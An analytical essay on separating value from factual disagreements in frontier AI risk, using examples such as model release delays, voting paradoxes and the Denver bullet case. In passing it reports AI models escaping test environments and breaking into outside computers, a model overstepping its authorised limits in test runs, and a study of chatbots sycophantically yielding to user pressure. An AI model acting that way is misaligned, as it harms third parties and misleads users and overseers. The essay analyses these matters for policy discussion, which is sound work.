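# Setting out value disagreements about frontier AI risk

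## What do people disagree about when they disagree about frontier AI risk?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike software built for one job, such as playing chess, a single frontier model can write code, answer medical questions and search a server for security holes. In late 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

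People disagree about how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, in return for what, and who should decide. The argument intensified in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' computers. By autumn it had widened into calls to slow the whole industry. Some of this disagreement is between people who value safety and people who value progress, who may differ even when they expect the same consequences. But people who want the same things can also disagree because they expect different consequences, and the two kinds of disagreement look much alike from outside.

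### Who has a stake

A stakeholder is a person or body that makes decisions about frontier AI, regulates it, or lives with its effects. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one risk-management standard whose stakeholders range from customers and suppliers to affected communities and "society at large", but three broad groups are enough to follow the argument.

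Developers, the companies that build the models, stand to gain revenue and a lead over rivals, and many of their staff also believe that they are bringing forward cures and scientific discoveries. As an example of the sums involved, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and announced a delay to its next model eleven days later. A developer that delays a model loses sales and market position, but a release that goes wrong damages trust in the company and perhaps leads to regulation.

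Regulators gain if they prevent serious harm without stifling something useful, and they can fail at either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Elected officials also answer to voters, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a broad backlash against AI in the November US midterm elections.

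Affected publics are everyone else, and their interests differ. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and these users stand to gain from better ones. A patient with an untreatable disease may have the most to gain. A junior programmer may lose a job, and a model under test may break into the servers of a company that had no part in the test. Most of these people have no say in when a model comes out.

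### Three safety tradeoffs

A safety tradeoff is a choice in which lowering a risk means having less of something else people value, such as speed, access, privacy or competitive position.

**Releasing a model with strong cyber capabilities.** On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find security flaws and to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to build exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Outsiders have verified little of this. Releasing such a model is difficult because, as Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, a defender tests a server by trying to break into it, which is also what an attacker does. OpenAI therefore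 opened the model only to a small group of approved security customers.

Security and access are in conflict here. Releasing the model widely would harm whoever runs unpatched software and their customers, while restricting it would put the burden on defenders outside the approved group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a complaint from some security researchers that limits on OpenAI's access tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use freely downloadable models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with little money, which would shift part of the burden back to the company.

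Not everyone accepts that security and access conflict. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more computing power and control the software under attack, so wide access with good monitoring makes everybody safer. If he is right, restrictions reduce access without improving security. He notes that AI tools for deceiving people have existed for a few years without transforming what attackers do. That seems weak evidence about exploit-writing, which is a different skill. His disagreement with the restrictions is mostly about their effects, since he wants security as much as anyone at OpenAI does.

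**Publishing model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model. Small firms, academic researchers and countries without a frontier developer of their own gain most from this, since they no longer depend on a foreign company's prices and permissions. Users can also keep their data on their own machines. But the developer can't monitor or recall copies on other people's computers, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. Deciding whether to publish therefore means weighing harm to future victims of misuse against the loss to people who would have built on the weights.

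How much danger a model seems to add depends on what it is compared with. Developers increasingly speak of *marginal risk*, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found them using quite different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model, or a competitor's model. Suppose a new open model is slightly better at writing exploits than the best one already available for download. It adds little risk compared with that older model, but a lot compared with the world before any such model existed. Both calculations can be correct, and if each developer compares its new model only with the last release, total risk can rise without any developer's figures showing it.

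**Delaying training to improve safeguards.** On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of building a model and uses the most computing power. The company said it would use the delay of at least six weeks to protect its model weights against theft and to work on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

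Safety competes here with commercial position and earlier medical benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the same executive, Amodei, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic's shareholders bear the commercial cost of waiting. Any medical harm would fall on sick people who had no part in the decision. The size of that harm is unclear, because cures also depend on clinical trials and manufacturing, so delaying training by six weeks may not delay a cure by six weeks.

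### What the word "risk" contains

Someone who calls a model "too risky" appears to be reporting a measurement. Usually the remark contains at least two claims. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and safety engineers often write it as a product:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

Probability is a factual matter, even when nobody knows the number. Severity is partly factual too, since it includes things like how many computers would fail and for how long. But calling one outcome worse than another, or twice as bad, requires a judgement about what matters, and the formula gives no result without it.

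People can agree on the probability and size of a loss and still disagree about how much it matters. Amodei worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might soon be able to take over large parts of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage is $200 billion and the chance, purely for illustration, is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $200 million. A certain loss of $200 million, spread over many insurers, has the same expected loss. A person who ranks dangers by expected loss will treat the two alike. Another person will say that a society can absorb the certain loss but might not recover from the catastrophe, and will pay far more to avoid the catastrophe. Measuring all harm in dollars is also a choice, and dollars are a poor measure of deaths or lost privacy.

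Then someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but the limit itself did not come from an experiment. Frontier AI has few limits of this kind. Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity, its highest level. That rating describes what the model can do, but it doesn't specify how likely anyone is to be harmed or how much harm would be too much.

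### Five kinds of premise

Arguments about frontier AI draw on five kinds of premise, or claims on which a conclusion rests. OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, can illustrate all five. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The premises below are invented, but someone arguing about whether the company should have delayed the release might use similar ones.

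| Kind of premise | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a term covers | "Unauthorised behaviour" covers every step outside the user's instructions, harmless or not. |
| Current fact | How things stand now | GPT-6.1 Astra takes such steps more often than the model it would replace. |
| Forecast | What will happen | A rival will release an equally capable model within three months. |
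| Causal claim | What brings about what | Two more months of work would halve the number of such steps. |
| Evaluation | What is good or bad, and what matters more | Sparing outsiders a break-in matters more than giving customers a better tool two months sooner. |

Disagreements about current facts, forecasts and causal claims are all factual, even when the facts lie in the future. A value disagreement would remain even if the parties agreed on all of these. Differences in definition can contribute to either kind of disagreement, and people often overlook them. For example, if "unauthorised behaviour" covers only harmful steps, the same test logs give a lower rate than they would under a broader definition, even though nobody has measured anything wrongly.

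Forecasts and causal claims are easy to confuse. Two people may both expect a rival's release within three months if things continue as they are, but disagree about whether a delay by OpenAI would change that. One thinks the rival will release whatever OpenAI does. The other thinks OpenAI's restraint would persuade the rival to wait, much as Amodei holds that responsible practice at one company leads the others to follow.

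In ordinary speech, people often mix factual claims with value judgments. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which combines a fact about how the model behaved with a judgment about how well a model ought to behave before release. The mixture can be harder to notice when people cite numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports on tests that left out the safety instructions the model has in normal use. GPT-6 Cyber overstepped its limits in 0.07% of the graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but if the rate held outside the tests, there would still be 700 violations in a million runs, and the tests could not show whether that is few enough. Separating the facts from the value judgments in such remarks requires its own methods, because a sentence's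 grammar rarely shows which kind of claim it makes.

### Merging and setting out

A group that disagrees about a release can either merge the positions or set them out. Merging produces a single position by averaging, voting or drafting a common statement. Setting them out means recording each position with its reasons and showing where they differ, without producing a single verdict.

Suppose OpenAI asks four people how long to delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of product and an advocate for patients with an incurable disease want no delay. A regulator's adviser says 12 weeks, and a hospital's head of computer security says 24. The average is nine weeks, which none of them proposed. A vote on whether to delay at all ends in a tie. All four could sign a statement that "the release should proceed at a responsible pace".

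Setting out the same disagreement means asking each of them why, and the record might look like this:

- The head of product puts the safety of outsiders first, but believes that faults come to light faster once a model is in use, so that delay protects nobody.
- The hospital's security head also puts outsiders first. She believes that faults which surface in use surface at her hospital's expense, and that further testing would catch most of them.
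- The regulator's adviser thinks that nobody yet knows how often the model oversteps, and 12 weeks is how long independent testers need to find out.
- The patients' advocate accepts everything that the security head believes about the faults. She expects the model to speed up medical research, and she holds that months matter more to dying people than a higher chance of break-ins matters to everyone else.

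The two people who want no delay have different reasons. Good evidence that further testing catches most faults should change the head of product's answer, but not the patients' advocate's, since she already believes it. The head of product and the hospital's security head gave answers 24 weeks apart, and they disagree about a causal claim that somebody could investigate. Identifying these differences does not determine when OpenAI should release.

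Published work on AI policy shows both habits. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, complains that governments, companies and the public discuss AI safety in fundamentally different ways, and recommends narrower meetings where consensus would be easier to reach. Clearer disagreement is at most a step towards that consensus. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* instead tries to state each view in terms its serious proponents would recognise. On regulation, it contrasts people who want precaution where harm may be irreversible with people who trust society to learn through trial, error and legal liability.

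That sets out the disagreement, but only coarsely. The precautionary side, as the Cosmos Institute presents it, also believes that commercial pressure prevents any single company from slowing down, and the other side believes that bad regulations are hard to undo. Both are causal claims, and evidence could count against either. Calling the disagreement philosophical makes it easy to mistake these claims for matters of temperament.

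## Why set a disagreement out instead of merging it?

Recording four people's reasons takes longer than averaging four numbers, and somebody still has to decide about the release afterwards. The extra work is worthwhile only if merging loses something, and the clearest evidence that it does comes from simple vote counting.

### Votes on reasons and votes on conclusions

Suppose that a developer, a regulator and a representative of the public must decide together whether to delay a model. They agree that they should delay it only if two premises both hold:

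- P: this model poses a serious risk.
- Q: a serious risk justifies delay.

The developer would delay a seriously risky model but doesn't think this is one. The public representative thinks the risk is serious but believes people should have the model's benefits anyway. The regulator thinks the risk is serious and that a seriously risky model should be delayed.

| | P: serious risk? | Q: would that justify delay? | Delay? |
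|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | no | yes | no |
| Regulator | yes | yes | yes |
| Public representative | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the three vote directly on whether to delay the model, they reject the delay two to one. If they instead vote on each premise and let the conclusion follow, both premises pass two to one and they delay the model. The majority's answers contradict one another even though each person's answers are consistent.

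Majority votes on separate premises can support a conclusion that most of the voters reject, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and a different two that the defendant's conduct would breach it, though only one judge thinks the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They vote on three premises: that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Every premise therefore passes by two to one, but all three workers oppose the purchase because each rejects one of the premises.

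A cleverer voting rule doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining yes-or-no judgments on connected questions can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, provided that each person's own views are consistent;
- count everyone equally, so that swapping two people's answers changes nothing;
- treat every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the members' answers to it;
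- always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

The theorem shows that every such rule fails for some combination of views, but voting still works for many others. For example, if the developer had rejected Q as well, the majority would have accepted P and rejected both Q and delay, which is consistent. An odd-numbered group always reaches consistent majority views if its members can stand in a line such that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Discussion may bring people closer to such a line-up.

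Groups can also give one member the final say, or endorse only what everyone accepts, which often means doing nothing. Or they can agree that votes on the premises settle the matter. But List and Pettit point out that people disagree about which questions are the premises. Someone who is surest that delay would be wrong may reason backwards and conclude that P or Q must be false. In the example, anyone who foresees the three sets of answers can get a delay by calling for votes on the premises, or a release by calling for a vote on the conclusion. Pettit observes in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that telling the group to deliberate first doesn't settle which vote to hold, because members can debate the premises thoroughly and then vote on either the premises or the conclusion.

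The first three rows of the table already set the disagreement out, and they contain no contradiction because they attribute no opinion to the group. This advantage is modest, since a group that needs only a yes or a no can avoid contradiction by voting on the conclusion. The difficulty is for bodies that must also give reasons, as most regulators must. But the rows also show whose answer might change, as the four views on GPT-6.1 Astra do. Good evidence of danger could win over the developer, but not the public representative.

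### Values without a common unit

Averaging has a different problem because it needs everything on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin stressed that basic values are many and incommensurable, meaning they have no common unit of measurement. This view, known as value pluralism, underlies much of the liberal case for diversity that Dryzek and Niemeyer review in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*.

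Suppose a developer asks what share of its users' private conversations it should read to catch people planning attacks. A civil-liberties lawyer says none, because she thinks it wrong to read people's conversations without grounds for suspicion. A specialist in biological weapons says all, because one missed plot could kill thousands. If the developer averages their answers and reads half, the lawyer still sees unjustified surveillance of an enormous number of people, and the specialist still sees half of the conversations in which someone might reveal a plot going unread. Reading half would make sense to someone who thought that privacy and protection trade off at a steady rate, but neither the lawyer nor the specialist thinks so.

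Even if the lawyer and the specialist are both willing to trade privacy against safety, they would weigh the two differently, and the average would imply a weighting that neither of them holds. An economist might point out that people make such trades all the time, and that even the lawyer would presumably let the company read one conversation to save a city. That seems right to me about the lawyer, and it counts against any claim that such values can never be weighed.

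If two testers have the same concerns and differ only over whether checking a model takes four weeks or six, an average of five weeks will probably suit both. But readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the people who gave them have the same concerns.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

People who can't agree on how to rank their values may still agree that the other side's values belong in the discussion. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus, or agreement on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate without agreement on which should win. They distinguish three forms of it, and the people arguing over GPT-6.1 Astra in the earlier example could reach any of them.

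*Normative* meta-consensus concerns values. The patients' advocate and the hospital's security head would have it if both accepted earlier treatments and protection from break-ins as legitimate reasons for choosing a release date, even if they still disagreed about which matters more.

*Epistemic* meta-consensus is agreement that a disputed belief is credible, meaning that a reasonable person could hold it, and relevant to the question. The head of product and the security head disagree about whether testing or use is the better way to find faults, but each could accept the other's belief as credible until someone collects good evidence. A credible belief can still be irrelevant. A rival's chief executive may be untrustworthy, for example, but that has no bearing on how often this model oversteps its instructions.

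*Preference* meta-consensus concerns the choice itself. The parties might rule out releasing any untested model and arrange the remaining options by breadth of access: nobody, vetted security teams, paying customers, everyone. Someone who thinks in these terms and most wants access for vetted teams will prefer access for paying customers to access for everyone. Someone who thinks a powerful model should be open to everybody or nobody doesn't fit the arrangement. The more people fit it, the less likely majority votes are to go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. When that happens, whoever decides the order of the votes can choose the winner.

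The evidence that people can reach such agreements comes from a few cases. In one, 12 citizens spent four days in 2000 discussing the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in north-eastern Australia. Two of the viewpoints identified in *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) put the environment first. People who held one wanted to close the road, while people who held the other wanted to improve it because they believed less soil would wash off a better surface.

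At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four of the 12 jurors, and a middle option, stabilising the steep slopes, would have beaten each of the others in a two-way vote. By the end, seven jurors wanted the road closed, and the group agreed that the real choice was between closing it and everything else. One small jury's discussion of one road is limited evidence, but it moved the group to one end of the range, which nobody would have predicted by averaging the opening positions.

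A harder case was a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, whose 60 to 70 participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. Neither side changed its values. They eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral perspectives, and accepted a set of measures that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men. Each side still objected to one of these measures. When someone afterwards asked whether being gay was a lifestyle choice, the argument nearly got out of control, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

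I am cautious about applying this result to AI. In Colorado, different communities could receive different measures. But a developer that publishes a model's weights for people who value openness also publishes them for everyone else, and mutual recognition does not lessen the conflict over whether to publish them.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also set conditions for meta-consensus. People should reach it through relatively uncoerced discussion, because leaders can manufacture one by attaching their preferred option to a popular symbol and the alternative to a hated one. In AI policy, leaders could use talk of "beating China" or "killer robots" this way. The participants, not an observer, should work out what the agreement covers, and it should not be so loose that it admits every view. Dryzek and Niemeyer would exclude Nazi values, "crackpot science" and preferences for other people's suffering.

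They would also refuse to treat a factual claim as credible if its only support is research that partisans funded or carried out. They have in mind climate scepticism funded by fossil fuel companies, but the rule would have odd effects on frontier AI, where developers do much of the research on models that outsiders can't fully examine. It would exclude OpenAI's account of what GPT-6 Cyber found in Firefox until someone else checked it, which may be reasonable. But it would also exclude a developer's report that its own model had misbehaved, which is more believable because it goes against the company's interest. Whether outsiders can check a claim seems a better test than who paid for it.

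Niemeyer and Dryzek later added a standard, inter-subjective rationality, which requires that people agree about what to do when, and only when, they agree about the reasons. The developer and the public representative don't meet it, since both oppose delay but they share neither premise. I'm not sure this is a fault. Each has a consistent case for voting no, and many useful agreements rest on different reasons. But one test result could end such an agreement, and a vote count wouldn't show that risk.

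### Merging inside AI systems

Companies also merge disagreements when they build AI systems, usually without anyone treating it as a political decision. Developers pay people to label posts as hateful or harmless, compare a model's answers, and attack a model to find its faults. When these people disagree, developers typically take the majority's answer or the average.

Merging a disagreement can lead to what Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, call perspectival homogenisation, where some part of the process removes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. They cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic, or failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. The people who could have caught such errors may be a minority of the labellers, in which case a majority vote discards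 their answers. Hiring a few more people from the affected group may not help, since belonging to a group doesn't by itself give someone the relevant knowledge.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can matter even when a task has a correct answer, though many developers assume it is then only noise. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices that a model's output threatens someone's privacy because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. If four colleagues miss the danger, the majority verdict is "safe" and her correct answer looks like an outlier.

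They draw on four lines of research to explain why disagreement can improve what a group knows:

- People with different backgrounds bring different knowledge, and expecting others to differ makes them share more of it.
- People who have worked together to understand and resist an injustice may recognise it where others don't.
- Opponents press each other for reasons, and each side looks for evidence that the other would not have sought.
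- The fact that informed people disagree is itself a reason to be less confident, which users can't take into account if they see only the final label.

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue from existing research and report no new experiment. Their argument supports setting a disagreement out only under certain conditions. Most of the benefits come from people questioning each other, so a file of positions that everyone wrote alone would miss much of them. Asking each person to justify their verdict would recover some. Interaction also takes time and causes friction, which may not be worth it for routine labelling.

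Even if developers preserve a variety of views in a model, its users may not encounter them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whoever is talking to them. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. A model might tell both supporters and opponents of a delay that they are right. It would then express both views across its conversations, but each user would see only the view they already held.

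Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to do three things when values conflict. *Scoping* means marking a view as one among several. *Signalling* means naming the conflict. *Repair* means changing position only for a reason, such as new evidence, and not because the user insists. For each occasion on which a user pushes back, they compute

score = S × G × R

where S and G are 1 if the model scopes and signals and 0 if it doesn't. R is 1 if the model holds its position with a justification or changes it for a good reason, 0 if it simply gives in, and in between for mixed cases.

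The study tested this in 198 invented conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. In each, the user made a contested claim and then insisted on it without adding evidence. Claude moved towards the user in 73.2% of conversations and GPT-4o in 81.4%. Coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's changes of position and 11.2% of GPT-4o's rested on reasons. Claude's average score was 0.34 on contested factual claims and 0.14 on personal relationships, so it maintained disagreement least well where there was no fact to check.

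The figures deserve some caution because the study is small and newer models have replaced both of those it tested. In a third of the prompts written for Claude, the user's claim was also broadly correct, so moving towards the user may not have been a failure. After coders in a pilot disagreed too often about which changes rested on reasons, the team told them to count doubtful cases as giving in, which lowers the scores by design. And because the formula multiplies its terms, a model that firmly and correctly tells a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, with the evidence, scores zero unless it also acknowledges some limit to its perspective or knowledge.

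Vishwarupe and colleagues also acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that a rubric written by academics may treat changing one's mind in response to an appeal to lived experience as giving in. Their study concerns chatbots, not negotiations between stakeholders, but the distinction between persuasion and pressure applies to people too. If a regulator drops its demand for a 12-week delay, it matters whether new test results persuaded it or a minister pressured it, and a joint statement would read the same in both cases.

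### Consensus and power

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues for agonism, the view that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that a supposedly rational consensus conceals the power of those who shaped it. Dryzek and Niemeyer report that she calls the pursuit of universal rational consensus "the real threat to democracy". She wants people to treat their opponents as adversaries with legitimate positions instead of as enemies.

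Iris Marion Young, a political theorist with similar concerns, described how the concealment works. When a group asks its members to set aside private concerns for the common good, the more powerful members' idea of that good tends to prevail. For example, a developer might invite its critics to draft a statement on the "responsible pace" of releases, a phrase that already assumes the releases will go ahead. A programmer who expects to lose her job is told that employment is outside the meeting's scope. She can then sign, which lets the developer cite her agreement, or refuse and look unreasonable.

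Agonists have a point about meetings that end in a signed agreement, but their general claim, that conflict is permanent and agreement means someone has suppressed it, is hard to test. If both open conflict and agreement count as evidence for the claim, no observation could count against it. It is easier to check whether a particular agreement suppressed conflict, by finding out who set the agenda, who was absent, and whether anyone could have refused to sign without being penalized.

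Mouffe thinks that democrats should challenge differences that involve subordinating other people. She also accepts that democracy needs some consensus, though a "conflictual" one that stays open to challenge. Dryzek and Niemeyer take this as a sign that even agonists such as Mouffe depend on a normative meta-consensus. They also note that agonism offers little help to a group that has to make a decision.

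Agonism also poses a problem for setting a disagreement out, because whoever writes the record has power too. The table above has columns for two premises but none for the programmer's job, and it suits people who think in premises. Young believed that formal argument favours well-educated, well-off men, and she wanted room for personal stories. Letting the parties add columns and correct their own entries would reduce this problem, though probably not remove it.

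### The case for merging

The strongest philosophical case for seeking agreement comes from Jürgen Habermas. He argues that a law, which binds even people who dislike it, is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted process of discussion. People who accept a rule because of the reasons for it remain free while obeying it. On this view, a group that records its differences and stops has given up too early, since further argument might have shown that one side was wrong.

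Critics reply that no diverse society can reach complete agreement, and that groups which insist on it end up silencing people. The Bloomfield jury fits the first objection, since it split seven to five after four days of discussion. But the jury also gives Habermas some support, because reasons did persuade people. In any case, his argument does not defend averages or quick votes, which skip the exchange of reasons he cares about. Someone who hopes for agreement through reasons needs to know what the reasons are, so a record of them might be a good place to begin.

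Voting can also be defended as fair. List and Pettit describe as compelling the requirement to count everyone equally, which lets the result depend on the size of a majority but not on who belongs to it. A vote gives a nervous speaker with a strong hunch the same weight as a company's lawyer, while a record of reasons may give the lawyer more, because the lawyer's entry will impress readers more. I think this is a real drawback of setting a disagreement out, and a good reason not to let whoever argues best decide the outcome.

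However, giving each party an equal vote doesn't settle how to merge their views. In the dispute over delay, the three parties count equally whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion, but the two methods give opposite results. Equal votes for parties also don't give people an equal say, because the developer has the same single vote as the public representative, who may be speaking for millions.

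The last worry is that a record of dissent lends weight to views that don't deserve it. If 50 specialists agree and one doesn't, giving each side a column of equal length makes the question look open. A company that wants to avoid regulation could pay for the dissenting view. Fazelpour and Fleisher accept the danger, and suggest presenting views equally when they are equally well justified, and in proportion to their support when there is a justified consensus. A record can also show the evidence for each view, so that readers don't have to judge its strength by the length of its entry.

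Someone still has to decide what to exclude, and Mouffe would point out that whoever decides exercises power. One way to exclude less is to separate a person's values from the claims that come with them. Dryzek and Niemeyer recall that Martin Luther King appealed to the Declaration of Independence, which white Southerners also revered, without conceding anything to racism. Someone who says that AI risk is a hoax may also worry that large companies will use safety rules to shut out small competitors. The record should include that worry, though it can leave out the hoax claim for lack of evidence.

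## How can one tell a dispute about values from a dispute about facts?

One way to tell whether a dispute is about values or facts is to put the factual questions and the value questions to different people and see how much disagreement remains. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman did this for the city of Denver, which was arguing about bullets, and published their study in 1976.

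### The Denver bullets

In 1974 Denver's police chief recommended replacing the department's round-nosed handgun bullets with hollow-points. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, quotes Hammond and Adelman's account of what followed. The police complained that the old bullets lacked "stopping effectiveness", the ability to keep a person who had been shot from firing back. They also expected hollow-points to penetrate and ricochet less because they flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others answered that the new bullets caused far more injury and were nothing but outlawed "dum-dum" bullets.

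The "dum-dum" charge depended on a definition. According to *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, some people in the wider dispute replied that the Hague Convention allows only fully jacketed bullets, which would mean the traditional police bullet also broke the rule.

To outsiders, this dispute looked like a plain conflict of values between the lives of officers and the lives of the people they shoot. Both sides sought support from ballistics experts, and everyone argued for or against particular bullets. Dawes says that policymakers and ballistics experts ended up posing as each other.

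Hammond and Adelman divided the work differently:

1. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. Three things mattered: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. They had the ballistics experts rate each bullet on those three dimensions.
3. They looked to the policymakers for weights, to show how much each dimension should count. The policymakers couldn't agree, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights.
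4. They combined the weights with the ratings to give each bullet a score.

The ratings showed that a bullet could be better at stopping people and less likely to injure them badly, contrary to an assumption behind the dispute. Serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell together because both depend heavily on how far a bullet penetrates, while stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound. Hammond and Adelman found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them badly than either the standard bullet or the chief's hollow-point. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

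The two sides in Denver did differ over values, since they never agreed on the weights. But both had also made the factual mistake of assuming that a bullet with more stopping power had to cause more injury. Once the experts corrected this, the difference in values mattered much less, though it didn't disappear. Dawes notes that eight bullets were left after discarding every one that another bullet beat on either stopping power or harm and at least matched on the other. Someone who cared only about stopping power would still have chosen differently among those eight from someone who cared only about harm.

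Equal weights were not neutral either. Injury and bystander harm were almost the same measurement, so counting each as one third gave harm about two thirds of the score. A police union might have objected, but the parties accepted it, presumably because the winning bullet was better than the old one by everyone's standard.

It isn't clear how often frontier AI offers an option that, like the bullet, serves both values. Saxe makes this kind of claim in arguing that wide access to cyber models makes everyone safer, which denies that security and access conflict. But nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe through repeated tests, as ballistics experts can measure a bullet's effects by firing it into a test material.

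### Swapping premises

A cheaper test needs no panel of experts, only the parties' own premises. Suppose that each party would release a model if

p × L < B

where p is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe, L is the loss if it does, and B is the benefit of releasing it. Dividing both sides by B gives p × (L/B) < 1. The ratio L/B expresses how many times worse the catastrophe would be than the benefit is good. With invented figures, three parties might reason like this:

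| | p | L/B | p × L/B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | release |
| Regulator | 2% | 200 | 4 | refuse |
| Citizens' panel | 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 | refuse |

In a swap test, each party repeats its calculation with one of its two numbers replaced by an opponent's. If its conclusion changes, the disagreement came from that number.

| Who recalculates | With the other's p | With the other's L/B |
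|---|---|---|
| Developer, borrowing from the regulator | 2, refuse | 0.2, release |
| Regulator, borrowing from the developer | 0.2, release | 2, refuse |
| Developer, borrowing from the panel | 0.1, release | 2, refuse |
| Panel, borrowing from the developer | 2, refuse | 0.1, release |

The developer and the regulator disagree about a fact. Each would reach the other's verdict if it adopted the other's probability of catastrophe, but neither would change its verdict if it adopted the other's L/B, which is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the good the model does. The developer and the citizens' panel agree on the probability and differ only on L/B. Assuming they picture the same catastrophe and the same benefits, they disagree about values.

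The regulator and the panel both refuse. Good evidence that p is 0.1% would persuade the regulator to agree with the developer, but it wouldn't change the panel's position. If the evidence showed that p is 2%, the developer would refuse too.

Inverting each party's L/B gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still release, which is 1% for the developer, 0.5% for the regulator and 0.05% for the panel. The developer and the regulator therefore have different values, but the difference does not currently affect what either decides. If new research led both to put p at 0.7%, the developer would release and the regulator would refuse, and their factual disagreement would have become one about values. A swap test describes a dispute at the parties' current estimates, so they need to repeat it when the estimates change.

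Some disputes are about both facts and values. For example, the same developer puts p at 0.1% and L/B at 100, while an insurer puts p at 0.5% and L/B at 500. The insurer's product is 2.5, so it refuses. If the developer adopted just one of the insurer's figures, its product would be 0.5 and it would still release, so it would have to adopt both to change its mind.

If the insurer accepted either of the developer's numbers, its product would fall to 0.5 and it would release. The developer therefore has to persuade the insurer about only the facts or only the values, while the insurer has to persuade the developer about both. There is no good answer to whether this is "really" a factual dispute, because the two products differ by a factor of 25, and p and L/B each contribute a factor of five. Between the developer and the regulator, by contrast, the products differ by a factor of 40, of which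 p contributes 20 and L/B only two.

Few people have such numbers in mind, but the test also works without them. One can ask the developer, "If you came to believe what the regulator believes about the danger, would you still release?" If the developer honestly answers yes, more research on the danger won't settle the dispute.

### What the formula hides

Anyone who uses the formula p × L < B has already accepted several value judgements, even though the formula looks neutral because everyone can put in their own numbers.

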